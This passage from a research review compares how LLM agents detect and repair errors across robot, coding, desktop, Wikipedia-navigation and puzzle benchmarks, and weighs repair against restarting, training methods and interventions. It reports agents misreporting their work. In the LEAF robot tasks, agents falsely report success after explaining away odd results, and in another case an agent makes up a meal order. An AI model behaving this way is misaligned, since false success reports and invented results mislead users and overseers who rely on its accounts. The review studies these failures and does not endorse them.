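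Each model can also be compared with itself under the two sets of instructions. With detailed instructions, ten of the eleven models deviated on a smaller share of their steps, but eight recovered from a smaller share of their deviations, though for six of those eight the drop was about two points or less. DeepSeek's deviating steps fell from 21.3% to 13.5%, and its recovery rate fell from 82.0% to 69.9%. It was the same model both times, so it can't have lost any skill. The detailed instructions probably prevented the deviations that were easiest to correct, though they may also have made agents less likely to improvise a recovery.

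The selection of harder errors doesn't fully explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low recovery rate. GLM-5.3-Flash completed almost as many tasks and deviated less, but its recovery rate was about 12 points higher with either set of instructions. The two GPT models had the lowest recovery rates in both conditions, which suggests that the cause is specific to that model family rather than a result of model strength. The GPT models may stop sooner after a deviation, or their deviations may take them further from the route. Zhang and colleagues don't separate plan errors from execution errors, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

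### Robots and coding agents

GPT-5.6 Sol also repaired few errors in a robot benchmark where it was one of the weakest agents. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, gave six agents control of a simulated robot arm for 40 tabletop tasks, with three versions of each. Every task has a hidden trap that defeats the usual approach, such as a lock that opens only when the key turns counterclockwise. A first attempt is clean if the agent succeeds without making an error. The last column follows from the other two:

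| Agent | Clean first attempts | Succeeded after a repair | Share of flawed first attempts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.7% | 43.3% | 46% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 5.0% | 42.5% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.0% | 32.5% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.3% | 23.3% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 7.5% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0% | 7.5% | 8% |

The agents that succeeded most often also repaired the largest share of their flawed attempts, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But the traps are designed to make clean runs rare, so these agents had to rely on repair more than they would in ordinary work.

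The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 looks more like a trade. They succeeded on the first attempt almost equally often, but Opus had more clean runs and Astra more repairs. Opus kept hold of the object on 68% of its first grasps and Astra on 40%, and Xie and colleagues report that Astra fixed its own slips twice as often. If they mean the number of repairs, equal skill at repair would produce about the same result, because Astra missed nearly twice as many first grasps. In the last column, Astra repaired 52 of its 112 flawed attempts and Opus 39 of its 102, a difference small enough to be chance.

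In coding, Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) compares eight models on 99 tasks. The company used a language model to find and classify about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 had both the fewest errors and the highest recovery rate of the eight:

| Model | Errors per task | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per task |
|---|---|---|---|
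| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.09 | 87.0% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 3.04 | 83.5% | 0.50 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2.97 | 70.2% | 0.89 |

Qwen and Nemotron made errors about equally often, but Nemotron left many more of them uncorrected. This is good evidence against a general trade of repair for shorter paths, at least for errors that produce a message. Many errors in the study did, such as a missing command or a network address that the system couldn't find, but a coding agent that fixes the wrong bug gets no such message.

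Snorkel AI concludes that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates passed tasks from failed ones. Agents made 2.09 errors per passed task and 2.71 per failed task, but recovered from 95.0% of errors in passed tasks and 73.5% in failed ones. Part of the difference in recovery rates is to be expected, because an error that the agent can't repair will often make the task fail. The labels are also questionable, since Snorkel AI labels 42.0% of Nemotron's errors as fatal and 70.2% as recovered, so some errors must have received both labels.

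The mix of errors also affects the recovery rate in this study. Agents recovered from 85% of command-line errors, the most common category, but from only 35% of network errors, which they often had no means of fixing. A model that learned to avoid command-line errors would therefore have a lower overall recovery rate, even if it still recovered from each type of error as often as before.

Developers can also change an agent's error rate and repair rate separately. *GeoFaham* (2026) describes a team of agents that analyzes maps and other geographic data after disasters. With a better planner, the share of runs with an error stayed at 61.3%, but the share of errors repaired rose from 89.8% to 100%. With stronger execution agents, only 33.8% or 28.8% of runs had an error, and the agents still repaired all of them. These percentages are consistent with 80 runs per version, in which case the better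 planner would have led to only five more repairs. The errors were evidently easy to fix, so these results could hardly reveal a trade of repair for shorter paths.

In written answers, too, models that made fewer errors weren't clearly worse at repairing them. On two of the benchmarks in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, thinking models made fewer logical errors than instruct models and recovered about as often.

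### What a short path can mean

The hypothesis is also about path length, which is harder to interpret than it looks. An agent's average number of actions, $\bar{L}$, depends on how many it takes on an error-free run, $L_0$, how many errors it makes per run, $e$, and how many extra actions follow each error, $d$:

$$\bar{L} = L_0 + e\,d$$

Suppose both models in the earlier example need 20 actions without errors and 5 extra actions after each error. The weaker model makes one error per task and averages 25 actions. The stronger one makes 0.18 errors per task and averages 20.9 actions. Its path is shorter only because it makes fewer errors, since both models need the same number of actions for the route and for each repair. An agent that gives up as soon as something goes wrong will also have a short path, because $d$ is then close to zero.

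*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) reports both path length and a form of recovery. The agent must follow links from one Wikipedia page to another in at most 30 steps. The researchers count a loop whenever the agent returns to a page it has visited, and a recovery when it reaches the target after looping.

On easy games, Gemini 3 looped in 13% and won 62% of those. On hard games, it looped in 86% and won 10% of those. Its wins divide as follows:

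| Games | Won without a loop | Won after a loop | Total won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87% | 8% | 95% |
| Hard | 14% | 9% | 23% |

Gemini 3 won the easy games mostly by avoiding loops. On the hard games, nearly two in five of its wins came after a loop, although its recovery rate was much lower. Whether a model appears to avoid errors or repair them can therefore depend on how hard the tasks are.

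Comparisons between models are also evidence against a trade between repair and shorter paths. On games of medium difficulty, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 won 29% of its looped games and Llama 17%. On hard games, the highest recovery rates were 12% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 10% for Gemini 3, and most models' rates were close to zero. (The paper also gives Opus 4.5's rate as 1%, but that can't be right, because the model looped in 92% of hard games and won 18% of all hard games.) In a small sample of games, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 almost always acknowledged in their reasoning that they had returned to the same page, but often kept alternating between neighboring pages.

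Stronger models usually took shorter paths in the games they won. On easy games, Llama 3 1B averaged 12.9 unnecessary steps, GPT-5 averaged 1.8 and Gemini 3 averaged 0.8. But Gemini 3.1, which won more games than Gemini 3 at every level, also took more unnecessary steps. It averaged 1.5 on easy games and 5.8 on hard ones, compared with Gemini 3's 0.8 and 4.7. One likely reason is that Ziomek and colleagues count unnecessary steps only in games the model won. If Gemini 3.1 won some difficult games after long detours that Gemini 3 lost, those detours raised Gemini 3.1's average, while Gemini 3's steps in the same games weren't counted.

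*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) warns about this survivorship bias and reports that agents used tools less efficiently in failed runs than in successful ones. It suggests multiplying accuracy by efficiency to get a single score, but this would hide a trade because a gain in one could offset a loss in the other. It is better to compare path lengths only on tasks that both models complete. *VRL-Bench* (2026) makes a similar distinction when comparing methods of retrying failed computer tasks. It separates tasks that only one method eventually solves from tasks that both solve at different speeds, and most of the improvement came from solving additional tasks.

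A short path can also mean that the agent left something out. In *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 took about eight steps on the longest tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 16 to 20 on tasks with reference solutions of six to eight steps. Opus met the strict standard for success on 45.3% of all tasks, compared with about 41% for the GPT models. The paper describes the GPT models as efficient but prone to missing one final operation. More steps didn't always help, since some models kept inspecting the same things without finishing.

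Researchers should count tokens separately from actions, because an agent can take few actions but deliberate at length before each one. In the robot tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 23.3 million tokens per run and GPT-6 Astra used 4.3 million. These totals include repeated input and up to three attempts, so an agent that fails more often will have a higher total even if it uses the same number of tokens per attempt.

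Zhou and colleagues used LaRMA, a 2025 test framework, to compare the running time and token use of reasoning models and ordinary ones. The reasoning models generally finished faster, and most models used similar numbers of tokens. The researchers attributed the ordinary models' longer times to repeated rounds of processing. This is consistent with reasoning models taking shorter paths, but running time also depends on the speed of each model's servers, and the efficiency comparison doesn't measure how often the models repaired an error.

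### Stopping or starting again

An agent may have a low recovery rate because it stops trying, as GPT-5.4 did in most of its failed PlanBench-XL runs. A recovery rate counts those runs the same as runs where the agent kept trying and failed, although a user may prefer an honest stop to a wrong answer.

Giving up on a repair early can be sensible. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that when coding agents recovered, they usually did so within a few steps. Failed recoveries went on much longer, often because the agent kept working from a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, Duan and colleagues found a median recovery time of two steps for each of their three desktop models. An agent that has worked on a repair for twenty steps may therefore do better to start again.

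*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compares a restart with resuming from the point of failure. In one set of tests, a tool failed either early or late in the run:

| Time of failure | Restart: successes | Restart: joules per success | Resume: successes | Resume: joules per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12 of 12 | 2,428 | 9 of 12 | 3,781 |
| Late | 11 of 12 | 3,701 | 12 of 12 | 2,226 |

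Restarting used less energy per success than resuming after an early failure, when there was little work to repeat, but more after a late one. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense. A stronger agent that restarts after early errors could finish more tasks using less energy, yet a researcher who looks only for repairs in the original run would count more of its errors as unrepaired.

Restarting works only if the failed run did no lasting damage. An agent that has paid for the wrong flight and starts again will end up with two tickets. A fair comparison must therefore count restarts separately from repairs and check what the first run changed. In their robot tasks, Xie and colleagues count repairs within the first attempt separately from successes in later attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in a later attempt in 36.7% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 35.0%, so the two agents gained about equally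 from further attempts.

### Comparing models on the same errors

The best way to detect a real loss of repair skill is to start both models from the same checkpoints after an error, so that they face the same mix of errors. Also starting each model just before the error shows how much the error lowers its performance.

*AndroidFlux* (2026) compares how phone agents perform when they start one step before an error and when they start after it. Most models did worse when they started after the error, but the stronger specialized agents lost less performance. General-purpose models could also recover, though they were usually less robust around the error. This is evidence against the idea that stronger models trade repair for shorter paths.

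In SecondChance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered most often overall, but size predicted recovery poorly among the open-weight models. With a plan, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made more complete recoveries than the larger Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B in every environment. Dokme and colleagues also found that a model could complete a task without repairing its errors. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed the task check in 14 to 18 of its 38 help-desk runs at every level of help, but it corrected no errors without a plan.

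Larger models may improve at ordinary tasks faster than at recovery. *When Tools Fail* (2026) reports that fault tolerance and task completion don't grow at the same rate with model size. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions but were only slightly more resilient to disabled functions. Deliberation doesn't clearly make recovery worse, since the reasoning models in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* recovered about as often as their instruct counterparts.

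*When Tools Fail* also counts the extra tool calls agents make during recovery. As faults became harder to detect and more persistent, agents recovered less often and made more unnecessary calls. If stronger models traded repair for shorter paths, they should recover less often but make fewer extra calls than weaker models after the same fault.

No study has combined the measurements that a full test would need. Such a test would give a stronger and a weaker model the same plan errors and execution errors, then record how often each model repairs them, how many extra actions it takes, whether it stops or restarts, and how many tokens it uses. It would also count the actions each model takes on runs without errors.

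### Training that rewards short paths

Training could produce a real trade if it penalizes long runs. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and loses $\lambda$ points for every action. After an error, a repair would take $k$ more actions and succeed with probability $p$. If stopping costs nothing, the agent gains by continuing only when

$$p > \lambda k$$

If success earns a reward of 1 and each action carries a penalty of 0.02, a two-step correction with an 80% chance of success is worth trying. A new plan that takes 20 actions and has a 30% chance of success isn't, because the expected gain of 0.3 is less than the total penalty of 0.4. Training with this penalty would therefore discourage long repairs of plan errors more than quick repairs of execution errors. It might also discourage the agent from checking its work, since each check uses an action, and silent errors would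 then last longer. But it would encourage the agent to avoid errors and repair them efficiently.

The most direct test would measure the same model's recovery from fixed checkpoints before and after training with a length penalty, but apparently nobody has published one. In the closest experiment, Ziomek and colleagues trained the small model Qwen 2.5-7B to choose the link with the shortest remaining path to the target, one decision at a time. Its success rose from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games but only from 1.3% to 4.6% on medium ones, and it stayed at zero on hard ones. The model evidently learned to make better individual moves without learning to complete long games. The researchers don't report its recovery rate, so it is unknown whether the model also became worse at escaping from loops.

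Training on successful runs alone can improve success without improving recovery. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on clean demonstrations, its success on desktop tasks rose from 9.2% to 13.8%, while its recovery rate stayed at 0.35%. That rate was too close to zero to show a decline.

The best evidence that training can reduce repair skill concerns the training's domain rather than path length. In *AndroidFlux*, GUI-Owl and GPT-5.6 Terra, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason about screens, recovered better with reasoning turned on. Models trained to reason in other domains did worse with reasoning on when they started immediately after the first error.

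## What helps agents recover from each kind of error

A remedy helps an agent only if it supplies what the agent was missing. The agent may not know that it has made an error, may be unable to find the error, may have no sound state to go back to, or may lack the skill to make the repair. When Hu and colleagues gave hints to desktop agents, telling an agent that it had made an error mostly helped with perception errors, telling it where the error was mostly helped with planning errors, and neither hint helped with execution errors. In SecondChance, these two kinds of hint did little for most models, while a repair plan helped more.

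### A sound state to return to

Mazaheri (2026), in *REPOT*, tests the value of a sound state on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld, where the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The starting point is an approach called Program-of-Thought, in which a model writes a Python program that prints a complete list of moves. One illegal move ruins the whole list, even if the twenty before it were fine. RePoT keeps the good part:

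1. The model writes the program, and the software runs it to get the list of moves.
2. A simulator plays the moves one at a time until it reaches an illegal move or the end of the list.
3. If the puzzle is now solved, the run ends. Otherwise the model gets the position after the last legal move, up to four of the moves that led there, the moves now available and the simulator's error message. It writes only the remaining moves, and the simulator plays those too.

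To find out which part of this information matters, Mazaheri built a test called DERAIL-550. In each of its 550 cases, the software follows a correct solution for about a third of its length and then inserts a random wrong move. The model has to take over from there. Both models in the table deliberated at medium effort:

| What the model had to work with | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
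| The position after the wrong move | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| The same position and an error message | 20.7% | 3.1% |
| The last sound position and the wrong move | 83.1% | 40.4% |
| RePoT's full checkpoint | 80.7% | 59.6% |
| RePoT's repair call, restarted from the beginning | 82.4% | 94.5% |
| One move at a time, with a simulator that rejects bad moves | 13.1% | 4.5% |

Gemini recovered in 20.7% of cases with only an error message and in 80.7% with a trusted checkpoint. An error message was evidently not enough without a sound position to continue from. However, the two conditions differed in more than information, because the model with only a message was also shown the position after the wrong move.

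GPT-5.4-mini did best when it restarted from the beginning, which carries no penalty in a puzzle. The poor result in the last row suggests that a valid state isn't enough either. Even if a simulator rejects every illegal move, the agent can keep making legal moves that don't lead to a solution, so it also needs a plan.

Starting again also rivaled repair on ordinary puzzles. On 775 of them, repair with RePoT raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 86.3% to 96.9%, while writing a second program from scratch raised it to 96.6%. With reasoning turned off, the fresh attempt was clearly better (68.0% against 61.4%). For Gemini, repair was better (87.7% against 84.1%).

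The choice depends on how much of the failed plan is worth keeping. In a simplified version of Mazaheri's formula, repair beats a fresh attempt when

$$u\,r > b$$

where $u$ is the share of failed plans with a usable beginning, $r$ is the chance of repairing one of those, and $b$ is the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds after a failure. This assumes that repair never works without a usable beginning. If half of the failed plans have one and the model repairs 40% of those, repair rescues 20% of the failures. That is better than fresh attempts that succeed 10% of the time, but worse than ones that succeed 30% of the time.

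RePoT is best suited to execution errors, where a sound plan contains a step that breaks a rule. The replay stops only at illegal moves, so a legal but misguided move stays in the part of the plan that is treated as correct. In one failed case, all nine moves of a plan were legal but didn't reach the goal, and the model couldn't finish it. Most real tasks also lack an exact simulator in which to replay the plan. An airline's website would accept a search for the wrong Friday, so a replay would mark that step as sound.

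### Revealing the cause

An agent with a flawed plan may need to know why it failed. Xie and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with LEAF, their benchmark of robot tasks with hidden traps. They collected the cases each model had failed on its first attempt at eight tasks in which an object's shape or physical properties were misleading. Fresh agents then retried those cases with increasing amounts of help. Each retry started from the scene's initial state, so the agents needed a better plan but had no damage to undo.

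| Model | Told only of the failure | Also given the measured error | Also told the hidden cause | Also given a working fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13 of 30 (43%) | 16 of 30 (53%) | 28 of 30 (93%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 28 (29%) | 14 of 28 (50%) | 20 of 28 (71%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 of 36 (28%) | 9 of 36 (25%) | 22 of 36 (61%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |

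Telling the models the measured error, such as the distance between an object and its target, helped the two stronger ones somewhat, but telling them the cause helped all three much more.

In one task, Opus had to put two blue cubes into a box with a transparent lid. It left both cubes on the lid and reported success. It then retried, knowing only that it had failed, and its gripper stopped about two centimeters above the intended height. Opus decided that the cube had caught the front wall of the box, moved it sideways and tried again. Another Opus agent, which knew about the lid, found it by lowering its empty gripper, pushed the lid off the box and then placed the cubes.

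In the first retry, the agent treated a plan error as an execution error. It could not have placed the cube while the lid was on, however careful it was. This mistake was common. In 51% of the attempts where Astra or Opus missed the cause, the agent blamed a slip and adjusted its speed, force or distance. In another 33%, it took the odd result to be a normal part of the scene. No agent removed the lid in any of the 36 attempts by four models in the main test.

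Asking the agent to check its work did little about this. On two robot tasks with traps that were hard to see, telling Opus to verify every goal condition raised its success rate from 0% to 13%, compared with 88% when it knew the cause. Sinha and colleagues' instruction to recheck a running total had also barely helped. In 69% of their false reports of success on the two robot tasks, Astra and Opus had noticed something odd and explained it away. Lookahead, which reduced traps in the knowledge-graph tests, would also do little here, since an agent that doesn't know about the lid will predict that the cube falls into the box.

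An agent can sometimes work out why it failed from its own earlier attempts. Opus failed its first attempt in 57 cases where the scene could be reset. Within two more attempts, it solved 14 of these cases with no memory of earlier attempts, 22 with only the old images, 29 when it also had the robot's readings, and 36 with the full history. This seems to conflict with Letta's finding that a full history made agents worse at taking over failed runs. The results may differ because the robot agents saw their own attempts and started with a clean scene, whereas Letta's agents inherited another model's work and the damage it had done.

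Xie and colleagues also wrote LEAF-Lite, a short set of instructions aimed at these failures. The agent should test an assumption with a small, reversible movement before doing anything irreversible, recheck earlier subgoals after each new one, and change at least one important choice after a failed attempt. With these instructions, GPT-6.1-Sol's success within three attempts rose from 75.0% to 90.0%. The researchers derived the instructions from failures on the same 40 tasks, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

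### Repairs that fail

A repair has its own plan and execution, and either can go wrong. Moving the cube sideways was a bad repair plan. Sonnet's results show execution failures. Even with the cause identified in the third condition, it failed 14 of 36 runs, and Xie and colleagues attribute its gap with Opus to basic handling errors. In the main test, Sonnet kept hold of the object on only 30% of its first grasps, less than half as often as Opus. Each model retried its own failures rather than a shared set, so the comparison between them is approximate.

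Giving the agent a complete repair plan doesn't remove this difficulty. Opus did worse by three runs and Sonnet by one when given a working fix than when given the cause alone. These drops could be chance, and Astra did better with the fix. Xie and colleagues report that agents followed the fix mechanically and didn't adjust when an object was slightly out of place.

Repairs can also undo finished work. In the 13 tasks where the researchers tracked subgoals, Opus broke a completed step in 36% of attempts, for example by knocking blocks off their marks while closing a lid. Astra and Sonnet did so in about half. The agents restored everything they had undone in at most a third of those attempts. They usually ticked off a subgoal and never checked it again, so they didn't notice the damage.

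### Training on recoveries

Training might teach agents to recover if they lack the skill. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 50,000 examples of recovery from tool faults such as timeouts, invalid keys and malformed requests. They made the examples by inserting faults into records of tool use and having GPT-5 write the recovery. When a fault occurs at run time, the system also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored faults and applies its recommended response, such as waiting and retrying.

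These are the recovery rates on their main test:

| Model | Untrained | Trained on successful runs | PALADIN without stored faults | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training on recoveries helped three of the models far more than training on successes did. Llama did about equally well with either, so its advantage came from the stored faults. The lookup added 15 to 31 percentage points in all.

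The size of these gains is doubtful because GPT-5 wrote the training examples, simulated the tools and graded the runs. Its grading instructions also listed the expected response to each fault, which favors a system trained to give those responses. The paper's recovery rates for unfamiliar faults are the same as those on the main test, so they add little evidence that the skill extends to new faults.

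PALADIN addresses faults that produce a visible error and leave the agent's plan intact. A list of responses to error codes can't help an agent that opened the wrong year's tax return, because that mistake produces no error code. PALADIN also made runs longer. Gemma's efficiency score implies an average of 3.2 steps per task on the main test, up from 2.1.

Hu and colleagues targeted errors that agents make themselves and don't notice. Their method, ReRail, joins short desktop tasks into longer ones, so a result from one application becomes an input to the next. The software has the correct value for each stage, so it can find where a failed run went wrong. It then restores the computer to a point after the error and has Qwen3.5-35B-A3B try to continue, with hints that grow more specific after each failure. If every attempt fails, a stronger model tries. The researchers kept 8,577 continuations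 that passed an automatic check, removed the hints, and trained Qwen on them.

On OS-RecoveryEval, which uses a different set of tasks, Qwen's unaided recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.33%, or from 2 to 59 of 571 restart states. The researchers also trained versions with parts of the method missing:

| Training | Noticed the error | Recovered | Completed tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
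| None | 19.8% | 0.35% | 9.2% |
| Clean successes only | 22.2% | 0.35% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries with the hints left in | 17.0% | 7.4% | 11.1% |
| Recoveries from unchecked tasks | 23.8% | 13.0% | 17.2% |
| Full ReRail | 31.9% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

Training on clean successes alone did not change recovery. Part of ReRail's gain probably still comes from general competence, since an agent has to finish the task to recover. But competence can't explain all of the gain, because the version trained on unchecked tasks recovered more often than full ReRail while completing fewer tasks from a clean start. Hu and colleagues attribute that version's high recovery rate to redoing earlier work indiscriminately. This helps in a test where every run contains an error, but wastes effort or does harm when the run was fine.

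The trained ReRail model can repair at least some plan errors. In one case, it took over from Kimi-K3 on a request to reorder the user's usual meal. Kimi-K3 had searched for the restaurant without looking at past orders and later made up a meal. ReRail opened the order history, found the recurring item and completed the order. Hu and colleagues don't break down the results by type of error after training, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from repairing plan errors. The recovery rate fell from 16.2% immediately after the error to 5.0% after 15 steps, and to zero at 20 steps and beyond.

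### When to intervene

Agents repair about half of their errors without help, so intervening every time would often be unnecessary. Duan and colleagues designed ReCoF to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will repair it. The system uses the goal and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots. Several small classifiers trained on past errors estimate the chance of recovery, and a language model makes a separate prediction. A final formula combines the estimates with the language model's prediction, and the weight it gives each classifier depends on that prediction.

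On 238 test errors from desktop tasks, ReCoF correctly predicted whether the agent would recover about 75% of the time. Always predicting recovery would have been correct about 61% of the time. ReCoF identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would leave unrepaired, depending on the model. Duan and colleagues supplied the step where each error occurred, so these results assume that something else has already found the error. They also ran no interventions, so the results don't show whether helping an agent that ReCoF correctly flags would work.

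Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that acting on accurate predictions of failure can make results worse. They trained a small model to predict whether a run would fail. It ranked a step from a failed run as riskier than a step from a successful run about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On multi-step questions, undoing actions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38%, while neither intervention lowered GLM-4.7's by more than four percentage points.

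Their explanation is a balance between rescued and disrupted runs. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, $r$ the share of those that it completes with the intervention, and $d$ the share of its would-be successes that the intervention turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

so the intervention helps only when

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

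In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, the intervention turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures. It would therefore raise the overall success rate only if the agent failed more than 82% of tasks without it. The agent failed 89%, and in the full test a warning raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a 50-task pilot to estimate these quantities before deploying an intervention. An agent that fails 89% of 50 tasks succeeds at only five or six, so the estimate of $d$ will be very rough. It will also include ordinary variation between runs, because an agent may fail a task it passed the first time even without an intervention.

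The two interventions were also poorly suited to plan errors. Undoing the last action can reverse a wrong click but not a bad decision made ten steps earlier, and a warning doesn't identify where the error is or what caused it. A more informative intervention could have a higher $r$ and a lower threshold.

The same rule could apply to a single error, with $p$ as the chance that the agent won't repair it unaided, which ReCoF estimates. Suppose that help repairs 40% of the errors the agent would have left and spoils 10% of the repairs the agent would have made. Help is worthwhile if $p$ is above 20%. If help repairs only 20% and spoils 40%, $p$ has to be above 67%. After a visible slip, such as typing into the wrong field, $p$ is often low, and the agent may need only a step or two to fix the mistake. A suspected plan error justifies earlier help, ideally including the cause of the error, because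 the agent is less likely to find the error itself and will keep building on it until then.
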